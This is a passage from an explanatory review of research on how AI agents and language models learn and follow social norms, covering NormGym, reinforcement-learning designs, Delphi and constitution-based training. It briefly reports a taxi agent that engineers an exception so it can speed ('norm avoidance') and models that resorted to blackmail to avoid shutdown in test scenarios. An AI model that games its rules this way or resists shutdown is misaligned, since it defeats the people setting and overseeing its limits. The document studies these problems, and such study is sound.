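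The method can therefore separate a norm from a desire only if the learner already knows roughly what people want and what stands in their way. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that it does, which is reasonable in a simulated orchard where everyone wants apples. But a robot in a nursing home would have to learn the residents' wishes and the rules at the same time, from the same behaviour.

### The cost of treating norms one at a time

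Each of the 68 candidate norms could be in force or not, which makes 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possible sets of norms. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would need more than 9,000 years for a single update. The learner therefore uses a mean-field approximation, updating each norm separately as if it were the only one in force. This takes 68 small calculations per step.

The drawback of updating each norm separately is that evidence for one norm no longer lowers the probability of another that explains the same behaviour. Suppose that all three detours happened at lunchtime, and that the candidate norms include "keep off the lawn" and "keep off the lawn at lunchtime". Both rules predict the detours equally well, so separate updates raise the probability of each to 0.96, and the learner adopts both. An exact calculation over the four possible combinations, which adds the penalties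 when two norms are broken, gives each rule a probability of about 0.51 and gives only 0.04 to both being in force. Under the exact calculation, it is almost certain that there is a rule, but not yet clear which one.

### Five norms in an orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the learner in a simulated world where agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", followed five norms, including respecting other agents' territory, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner in apples. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment 13 times.

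By the end, the newcomer had adopted on average 83% of the norms in force (its recall). Earlier programs that learned norms by trial and error, without a model of the other agents, had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer had adopted were real (its precision). By these figures, it held about 13 norms, roughly nine of which did not exist. It picked up false norms along with true ones as it watched. Between a quarter of the way through and the end, its recall rose from 25% to 83%, while its precision fell from 47% to 32%.

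Some of the false norms overlapped with other norms, as the two lawn rules do. Others came from accidents of the environment. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move about while it was more than 55% dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". In practice, such a mistake could make a delivery robot that had only seen clean corridors stop at the first spill.

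The newcomer also missed a real norm. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner, but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because it treated the failures as evidence against the duty. People can easily tell a duty that is hard to fulfil from no duty at all, partly because they can see somebody trying. The newcomer's model of a planner includes random mistakes but not bad luck or lack of skill.

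In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. A ban on overpicking survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The community forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a newcomer could learn a role's duties only from the one other agent in that role. Every ten steps, uncertain agents also changed the set of norms they were trying out, so they abandoned long jobs halfway.

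In simulations, three learners that started with no norms converged on shared ones by copying one another's experiments. Many of these norms were useless, and one of the more frequent was a ban on moving while facing east. The learners never punished each other, so their own reluctance to break a norm was enough to sustain a useless one. A group of machines that learn only from each other could accumulate many such rules.

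### Evidence that comes in degrees

The orchard norms are either in force or not. Many real norms are less clear and less uniform, and a learner may have to combine evidence from a sign on the wall, a librarian's behavior and a child's. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach to each norm a context and an interval between 0 and 1. In their library example, the duty to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], while the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6]. The middle of the interval estimates how far the norm applies, and its width represents how much evidence is missing. A single probability would not separate the two, since 0.5 could mean either that people disagree or that there is no evidence.

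The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that does not require a prior. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. Before any evidence, the interval is [0, 1]. Each new source moves both ends towards 1 if it endorses the norm and towards 0 if it rejects it. Suppose the learner gives a weight of 0.8 to its previous interval and 0.2 to the new source. After one endorsement the interval is [0.2, 1], and after a second it is [0.36, 1]. If a third source rejects the norm, the interval becomes [0.29, 0.80]. The learner can also weight sources differently, for example by giving more weight to a librarian than to a child.

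For *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) collected the method's data by showing 360 participants photographs of scenes such as a library or a jogging path. Some participants judged which actions were permitted there, while others judged which were prescribed or which were prohibited. Those who judged permission accepted 97% of the actions that an earlier group had named for the same scene, but only 66% of the actions named for other scenes, and in the library only 43%. A norm learned in one place is therefore a poor guide to another, and the algorithm keeps a separate set of intervals for each context. *DS Theoretic Learning of ISA Comprehension Norms* applies the same theory to the politeness norms that robots need in order to understand indirect requests.

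These intervals measure how sure the learner is that a norm applies, but not how strongly people insist on it. For example, everybody may agree that something is merely frowned upon. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people agreed on how to rank such phrases by strength, placing "unacceptable" above "frowned upon" and below "forbidden". *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* proposes estimating a norm's strength from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they state the demand and how harshly they react to a breach.

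Another weakness of the interval method, which the Bayesian learner doesn't share, is that it can count a person reading in a library as endorsing the permission to read, regardless of what that person wanted. This is harmless for permissions, but applied to obligations it would treat any popular habit as a duty. Participants in the photograph study avoided the problem by stating outright what was allowed, but a robot in a corridor can't rely on people to do that.

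### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Other programs learn from demonstrations, which are records of people doing a task properly. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* cites work by Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, who write norms in linear temporal logic. This logic adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Knock before entering" becomes something like "always, if the robot does not knock now, it does not enter next".

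A program that searches for such formulas has to reject trivial ones, such as "The robot is always somewhere", which fits every demonstration. A useful formula is satisfied by the demonstrators but would often be broken by aimless behaviour. Because the learned norms are explicit statements, the program can detect when two of them conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent then tries to keep the total penalty for its violations as low as possible, with larger penalties for stronger norms and longer violations.

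*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning as a way to infer hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who obey them. The program is usually given the reward the experts are seeking, and it looks for a constraint that would explain why they don't collect all of it. In the lawn example, all ten walkers would take the detour if the shortcut were off limits, but the chance of all ten doing so without that constraint is less than one in a billion. When all ten take the detour, the program therefore infers that the shortcut is off limits.

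A strict constraint allows no exceptions, so one expert who crosses the lawn to reach somebody who has collapsed would refute it, whereas the Bayesian learner would only lower its probability. This inference also doesn't distinguish a forbidden route from a flooded one, since experts would avoid both. The program may then use what it has learned as a reward or as a limit on its actions, and the two can lead to different behaviour.

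### NormGym

None of these experiments shows whether a general-purpose AI model can pick up an unfamiliar norm by being among people. Li and colleagues built NormGym, published in November 2026, to measure this ability, which they call normative competence. A model with this ability infers a community's norms from its behaviour and its sanctions (visible penalties or signs of disapproval that follow a breach) and adjusts to them.

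The test takes place on a grid laid out as a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other places. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shares the room with scripted agents. One hidden norm is in force. Any agent that breaks the norm can still complete its move, but a red cross appears on the agent for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a breach and gains 10 for each of its two goals.

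All 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering how people usually behave. They fall into four families:

- **Access** (12 norms), such as "leave only by the left door".
- **Procedure** (11), such as "move only on even-numbered turns".
- **Coordination** (16), which are all ways of queuing, including zigzags and staircases.
- **Allocation** (11), such as seating people by the colour of their shirts.

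The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. At every step it acts and writes down what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm, so the newcomer can observe sanctions. Afterwards its stated belief stays fixed while it runs three new errands in the café and three in a place it has not seen. Li and colleagues arranged each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm. "Joint success" means reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

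| Tested | Joint success in the café (%) | Joint success in a new place (%) | Goals reached in the café (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3 | 0 to 4.0 | 3.0 to 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, better of two networks | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
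| Best human run for each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, so the main difficulty was finding out what the norm was, not following it or doing the errand. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to new places.

Fifty people took part, each with two norms, but Li and colleagues report only the best run for each norm because they wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. An average person might score well below the human figure of 88%.

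The reinforcement learning programs did badly even after a million steps of practice on each norm. Without penalties, one of them reached its goals every time in the café but broke the norm on most errands. When penalties were added, it spent more than half its steps waiting. An agent that stands still breaks few rules, so the researchers count only the errands it completes.

### Whose mistakes do the models learn from?

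Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were testing, to score how well every model's stated beliefs matched the true norm. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, but they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after other agents broke it, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

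In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, its observations included 173 such moves, none of which were penalized. NormGym penalizes every breach immediately, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the rule. The model dropped the rule only when it was itself penalized for something else.

Part of this difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt describes the newcomer's own sanctions in text, while the crosses on other agents appear in the picture. A model that reads text better than images would learn more from its own mistakes. But this could not explain why the models learn so little from acceptable behaviour, because the text also includes the other agents' positions.

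Like the newcomer in the orchard, the models infer rules that don't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious, meaning the true norm neither stated nor implied them. In one case the model correctly inferred a queue that bent to the left, but also invented an exit route and several no-go areas. Such extra rules may not show up in the scores unless they interfere with the errand.

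Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms and keeping the other 17 for testing. Training the model to pick the right norm from a list raised its accuracy on that exercise from 17% to 47%, and training it to judge whether another agent's move broke a norm raised its accuracy from 53% to 80%. But in the full test on unseen norms, joint success rose only from 0% to 3.9% after the list exercise and did not rise after the judging exercise.

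The best result, 13.7%, came from training the model both to choose acceptable actions and to judge other agents' moves. That is seven successes in 51 errands (three for each of 17 norms), too few to rank the training methods with any confidence. The trained models still barely revised their beliefs after watching others. Larger models might gain more from the same training, but nobody has tried this.

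### Telling a norm from a habit

NormGym marks every breach, but most communities don't. People fall silent or stop inviting the offender, who has to work out why. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) studies this harder case. The newcomer is a small language model that answers difficult exam questions. It can improve its answers by reading the reasoning of two other agents, but they share it only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The 48 norms include writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

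When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, it mostly failed to follow the norm, even with a leading model, and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message to fit the community before sending it. Some versions copy the style of the other agents directly. Others first write down a suspected rule, compare accepted messages with rejected ones, or keep track of what each agent seems to expect. The module helped a great deal, but results varied widely with the kind of norm and the model running the module.

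The researchers next gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module's written rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside. To test whether models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that limit, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers did not stop writing sonnets. With the strongest module model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and compliance with the norm fell by more than half.

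The same problem was milder in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. The two studies used different models and different evidence. In NormGym, a red cross shows which move caused the trouble, while in the other study the reply "No response." leaves the newcomer to compare whole messages.

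The evidence for that comparison is often available. If one agent writes sonnets and the other does not, and neither is shut out, the community cannot be requiring sonnets. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a better learner would ask whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular feature. The newcomer can sometimes test this counterfactual by sending a similar message without that feature and seeing what happens, which the nurse in the nursing home could not do.

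## Can a norm be learned as a reward or imposed as a constraint?

A program that has worked out a norm still has to follow it while doing its job. Many programs learn their jobs by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible in the long run.

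A designer can build a norm into this process by changing the reward, for instance by subtracting points for every breach. The designer can also change how the agent chooses actions, either by limiting what it may do or by making it compare actions by their breaches before their rewards.

### Penalties and priorities

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a driverless taxi with a customer waiting at the roadside. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and because there is a parking space nearby, the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road. The taxi has learned how much reward and how many breaches to expect from each action. The last two columns of the table add invented penalties.

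| Action | Expected reward | Expected breaches | Reward minus 30 per breach | Reward minus 50 per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 | 50 | 30 |

With a penalty of 30, the taxi stops on the road, but with a penalty of 50, it drives to the parking space at the speed limit. If the customer then offers a bonus of 100 points for being picked up on the spot, stopping is worth 200 - 50 = 150, and the taxi breaks the norm again. If rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one can outweigh any finite penalty. Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a breach, because that would raise a negative reward to zero and a second breach would carry no further penalty.

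Alcaraz's taxi keeps separate estimates of expected breaches and reward. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected breaches, which leaves driving at 30 or 50, and then picks the one with the higher reward. No bonus can therefore make it choose an action with more expected breaches.

A constraint works in a similar way. The designer sets a maximum number of breaches, and the agent looks for the most reward within that limit. The taxi drives at 50 if the maximum is zero and stops on the road if it is one. The two methods differ when every action breaks some norm. No action is then allowed under a maximum of zero, while a priority ordering still picks the action with the fewest breaches.

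Putting norms strictly ahead of reward can be too rigid. In another of Alcaraz's examples, one action is worth 10 points and carries no risk, while a second is worth 15 but has 0.2 expected breaches (for example, a one-in-five chance of a single breach). The agent takes the first, and would still do so if the risk were one in a million and the second action were worth thousands. Learned estimates are also inexact, so a meaningless difference between 0.999 and 0.998 can rule out a good action. Alcaraz therefore offers a version in which the agent ignores differences within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3, it takes the action worth 15. This brings back a trade-off between breaches and reward, and somebody has to decide how large the tolerance should be.

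### Learning several objectives at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives an agent a separate reward for each of its goals. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes a method of this kind by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It combines the reward for the task (R₀) with penalties for breaking norms (Rₙ) and rewards for praiseworthy acts (Rₑ):

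R = R₀ + w × (Rₙ + Rₑ).

An algorithm finds the smallest weight w at which every policy that maximises the total reward also maximises the ethical part. A finite penalty can therefore be enough, as long as rewards are limited and the designer knows the agent's world well enough to calculate w.

Dargasz used a small simulated world in which a robot carries a package across a bridge and people sometimes end up in the water, and calculated how much weight the robot must give to rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always started in the same place, but covering every situation required 3.56. The hardest case was a robot that was about to make its delivery and had to turn back for someone drowning. Agents usually value later rewards less, and at the rate Dargasz used in training, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. The rescue therefore needs a large weight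 to compete with a delivery one step away.

The calculation requires a list of all possible situations, which Dargasz had to estimate by sampling. It also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. A robot in a nursing home would not have a complete list, and its actions could have more than one outcome.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's behaviour instead of requiring someone to write it by hand. It finds a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice, but many rewards fit. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any behaviour, and doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged.

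Other ambiguities matter more, such as the size of a penalty. Suppose again that a shortcut across a lawn is worth 2 points more than the path around it. If people always choose the better route, any penalty above 2, whether 3 or 3,000, explains equally well why they stay off the grass. But if someone collapses on the far side, and helping at once is worth 100 points, an agent that inferred a penalty of 3, not 3,000, will run across the lawn. The Bayesian learner in the orchard avoided this problem only because its designers fixed the size of the penalty in advance.

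Noothigattu and colleagues used the method to teach an agent playing Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, even when the game awards 200 points for it. From demonstrations of the desired play, their program inferred a reward of -0.97 for eating a ghost and 0.003 for eating a dot. It also learned an ordinary points-scoring policy, and another algorithm switched between that policy and the one based on the inferred reward. One setting determined whether Pac-Man spared the ghosts or scored more points. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the inferred reward mixes the pursuit of points with the intended moral penalties, which leaves no separate standard for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

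Like other ways of learning from behaviour, the method can also mistake a convenient habit for a norm, as Alcaraz notes.

### Filtering the agent's actions

A norm-checking module, or shield, blocks forbidden actions without changing the reward. It can remove them before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Neufeld and colleagues built a module that uses a theorem prover to work out from written rules what the agent may do. People can read the rules, and no reward can outweigh them.

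Alcaraz objects that this kind of filter checks only the next action, so it can allow a lawful step that makes a later breach unavoidable. If every action is forbidden, the agent must choose among breaches it has never learned to compare.

A filter can also stop an agent from doing its job if the agent was trained without it. Dargasz found this in a world with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person standing still. A robot trained without the filter learned to take the shorter route, straight through the person. When Dargasz switched the filter on, the same robot kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. A robot trained with the filter on used the other bridge, completed all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody into the water.

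### Norms that depend on the past

A standard reward depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. When a robot opens a resident's door, the reward can depend on whether the robot knocked only if the description of the situation includes a record of knocking. Adding that record works for one norm, but each yes-or-no record can double the number of situations the agent has to learn about, so ten records can multiply it by 1,024. The temporal logic that Kasenberg and Scheutz use can express norms about earlier events directly, although a program still has to keep track of what has happened so far.

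Duties without a deadline are hard to impose as constraints. Dargasz imagines someone who has fallen into the water and cannot climb out, but who will not drown. The robot ought to rescue this person eventually. However long it waits, it could still do so later, so it never breaks the duty and never triggers a constraint. A reward for the rescue works better here.

Some duties arise only after an agent has broken another one. In a standard example in logic, taken from Dutch rules for holiday cottages, there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. A reward that subtracts a point per breach ranks the possibilities correctly, with 0 for no fence, -1 for a white fence and -2 for a red one. A constraint that allows no breaches cannot distinguish a white fence from a red one once the fence is up, because both violate it.

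Duties to make amends are harder to encode. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for breaking a promise and gains 2 for apologising. It will learn to break promises so that it can apologise. The designer can instead penalise the agent for not apologising, but then the agent needs a record of every promise it has broken.

Such a duty is also easy to confuse with an exception. If the rules allow fences beside the sea, a fence there breaks no rule, but a white fence elsewhere is still a violation. Alcaraz doubts that a program can easily tell the two apart without more expert knowledge.

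### Learning reasons from corrections

Dargasz's main robot uses filters for some duties and rewards for others. It builds on a design from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), in which a "moral judge" corrects an agent case by case and the agent gradually assembles a theory of what counts as a reason for what. In the bridge world, the finished theory has two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
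- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The robot starts with no rules. When it continues its delivery while someone is drowning, the judge sends it the duty it neglected and the fact that triggers that duty, and the robot adds the second rule. Two duties conflict when no available action satisfies both, for example when a person on the bridge stands between the robot and someone in the water. If the robot has not learned a ranking, it picks one duty at random. If the judge disagrees, the robot ranks the judge's rule above the ones it acted on and applies this ranking whenever the same facts recur.

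The rules determine what the robot ought to do, and separately trained neural networks determine how. A prohibition filters out forbidden actions while the robot continues its delivery. A duty to achieve something interrupts the delivery and gives control to a network that has learned, from rewards, to rescue people quickly. No reward has to weigh a rescue against a delivery or a push.

The judge in the experiment was a program that put rescuing first. After 100 episodes of feedback, the robot had learned the two rules and their ranking. Dargasz then ran 1,000 tests and compared the results with those of a multi-objective agent trained with an ethical weight of 3.45.

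| | Reason-based robot | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs in which the agent rescued everyone | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The 44 pushes match the 44 conflicts that the robot detected. The multi-objective agent had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The reason-based robot could not use this option because, at each step, its design accepts only the action its rescue network picks as fulfilling the duty to rescue, so waiting counts as a breach even when there is plenty of time. A human judge would probably want to tell the robot to wait, but can only add a rule or rank one rule above another.

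The multi-objective agent also learned where a person was going to fall in, and waited there. The reason-based robot often finished its delivery before the fall, so it made fewer rescues. The multi-objective agent is clearly better on these scores, but Dargasz treats its waiting as overfitting because it relies on the details of one simulation. The reason-based robot's ranking does not depend on such details, and people can inspect and correct it.

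Dargasz also found that the networks could be trained on a different version of a duty from the one the judge had in mind. The judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but the network was penalized only for pushing people, so the robot still walked onto the bridge. The judge wanted the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person, who was sometimes someone it had just pushed in. More feedback would not help, because feedback changes the rules, not the networks.

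### Exceptions that an agent brings about

Alcaraz's dissertation, presented in March 2026, deals with norms that have exceptions and people who disagree about what the exceptions are. In its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, each interested party has a software "avatar" that holds that party's arguments about when a norm applies. In the taxi example, the company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt from the ban on stopping. The police avatar replies that the exemption lapses when a parking space is nearby.

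The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with those that remain. Nothing attacks the argument about the parking space, so the exemption fails and the ban stands. If the taxi has stopped anyway, the program reports a breach, and the taxi updates its estimate of future breaches. The taxi can work without the avatars after training, so the company and the police can keep their arguments private.

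Alcaraz tested the architecture on a grid of 100 squares with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. In a second version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had picked up a passenger. The taxi then reached the maximum score of 140.5, again without breaking a norm, but it did so by waiting until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counts as late and may speed.

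Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance", meaning that the agent arranges for an exception to apply and then takes advantage of it. Some people did the same during the Covid lockdowns by adopting dogs, because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Counting breaches doesn't detect norm avoidance because the agent never breaches the norm.

The proposed remedy compares what the agent did with what else it could have done. For each norm, the agent learns how likely each action is to trigger an exception that lifts the norm. It counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The agent first avoids breaches, then avoids acting against norms it has lifted itself, and only then considers its goals and reward. The most elaborate version also allows for legitimate reasons to lift a norm. For example, a tram that may speed when it is late should not linger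 at a stop to collect extra passengers and then speed to the next one, but it may have a good reason to wait at an unusually busy stop.

Alcaraz devised six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case, while three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and all six. Each case has only a handful of situations and involves no chance, so the perfect score shows that the definitions work as planned, but not that the method would work on a real tram. The remedy also does not cover agents that lift norms for one another.

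Another part of the pipeline, the ARIA algorithm, extracts exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour once somebody has identified the norm. Alcaraz tested the parts separately, and the taxi started with norms and arguments already written out. The experiments therefore do not show whether exceptions extracted from data would be good enough to train a taxi.

### Which "ought" do these agents follow?

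In an August 2026 paper, Knoks and Slavkovik ask what it could mean to call a reinforcement learning agent's action right. They report no experiments. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "ought", "good" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains.

A reward comes in degrees, as goodness does, so it can represent how good an action is, or perhaps a reason for taking it, but not whether the action is right, because an action is either right or wrong. On one analysis, the agent ought to take an action if it is part of the best policy, so an action that loses points now can still be right. Calling it morally right requires a separate moral reward, because an action that serves the agent's task may be morally wrong. Even then, a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, but a promise and a danger to someone's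 life seem to be reasons of different kinds.

A moral reward is not necessarily a sensible one. In "Cake or Death", an early example by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether the ethical choice is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It learns to ask first. But if the answer is "kill", the agent earns 3 points for killing, so killing is right by the example's own standard.

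Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the multi-objective approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which can give each value its own reward, but they criticise its fixed order of values. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that the approach counts success at the agent's own task as an ethical value. Unless this value comes last, the agent will sometimes put its task before morality. They do not consider their criteria decisive, and they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about the underlying concepts.

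They also favour designs that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons behind it. Dargasz's robot can do this by tracing a rescue to the fact that someone is in the water, but its ranking of rules is as fixed as the order of values that they criticise. A robot would avoid this limitation if its reasons could gain or lose weight as other facts changed, as the child's promise to eat the cake loses weight once the mother releases the child from it.

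## How do language models acquire norms, and can a specific one be taught?

A language model picks up its first norms as a by-product of learning to predict the next word in a lot of text. To continue a story about a man shouting in a library, it has to predict that somebody will hush him. Developers then train the model further on human judgments, written principles, or both.

Language models learn a lot about norms from general text, but unevenly. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of everyday situations with those of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched the crowdworkers 60% of the time without examples in the prompt and 83% with them. The later GPT-4 matched them just under 80% of the time without examples.

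### Collections of human judgments

Around 2020, researchers began collecting enough moral judgments to train language models. Social Chemistry 101 consists of crowdworkers' rules of thumb about everyday conduct, each paired with an action and a judgment of it. Moral Stories turns this material into seven-sentence stories. Each story gives a norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, and the consequence of each action. The ETHICS dataset has five parts, on justice, duty, virtue, utility and common sense. In the part on duty, for example, a model must judge whether an excuse is reasonable, and in the part on utility it must judge which of two situations is more pleasant.

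Jiang and colleagues combined these datasets with one on social bias to make the Commonsense Norm Bank. It holds 1.7 million judgments, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry. They used it to train Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Delphi takes a description of an action and returns a short verdict, which can depend on context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

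Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on situations that were not in its training data. When trained on only a thousandth of that data, it still matched them 86.9% of the time. The underlying model had therefore probably learned most of what Delphi needed from general text and from questions about everyday common sense.

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found strange verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors could also easily get it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements.

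Jiang and colleagues measured one kind of bias by pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to form statements that each group has each right. Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of these statements, and its bias was strongest against groups such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned something about both how the world treats poor people and how people think it should treat them.

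### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that any system like Delphi is "unsafe at any accuracy". Delphi's makers described it as a model of descriptive ethics. A survey can describe what people think by giving the share who hold each view, but Delphi outputs "It's wrong", which amounts to telling the user not to do it.

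Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth because the ox has a true weight, but they deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. They add that a majority view can be a prejudice, as hostility to Roma people is in parts of Europe.

Talat and colleagues argue that societies revise their ethics through debate, and nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it responsible. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments, but not for the new ones that a model derives from them. Some of Delphi's judgments are not moral ones, such as its verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. Talat and colleagues would prefer developers to build in safety features directly, as carmakers do with seat belts, which work without the car needing to understand ethics.

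The 2025 journal paper on Delphi amounts to a partial reply. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for the principles behind many people's judgments of particular cases. Jiang and colleagues argue that starting from cases leaves less room for researchers' own values than choosing principles would, and that it better handles conflicts between principles, such as when a lie would spare someone's feelings. They present the Norm Bank as a record of what its participants thought and do not endorse every judgment in it.

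They concede that this method absorbs whatever prejudices the participants share. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must also be able to correct judgments about cases, and a hybrid version of Delphi is an attempt to apply this idea. It splits a query into parts, collects verdicts on them from Delphi and from ten general moral rules, and searches for the most consistent combination. If the query is about genocide for the greater good, a rule against killing can override a favourable verdict on "achieve a greater good". This addresses the complaint about prejudice better than the one about authority, since users still cannot contest the verdict.

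### Training on written principles

AI companies now write down the principles they want their models to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. It is about 20,000 words long and plays a direct role in training, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). An earlier version focused on explicit principles (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026), while the current one relies more on judgment in the situation. OpenAI calls its equivalent, the Model Spec, a target for training and evaluation, and does not claim that its models already meet it (*Our approach to the Model Spec*).

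*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets out a training process of this kind in three stages:

1. A language model writes many documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. The model in training learns from these in the same way as it learned from ordinary text.
2. A language model writes questions to which one of the rules applies. Another answers them with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to consider it while reasoning, a technique known as deliberative alignment. The researchers discard answers and reasoning that conflict with the constitution. They then train on the rest without the constitution in the prompt, so that the model learns to answer as if it were there.
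3. In reinforcement learning, a further model checks each new answer against the constitution, and its score serves as the reward.

Anthropic has tested whether it helps to teach a model reasons as well as behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then regenerated the good answers with instructions that drew out more ethical reasoning, and training on these answers with the instructions removed lowered the rate to about 3%.

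The assistant behaves well in both sets of answers, so the reasoning seems to have made the difference. But the reasoning may not be the only cause, because the most successful instructions also called for openness and deference to humans.

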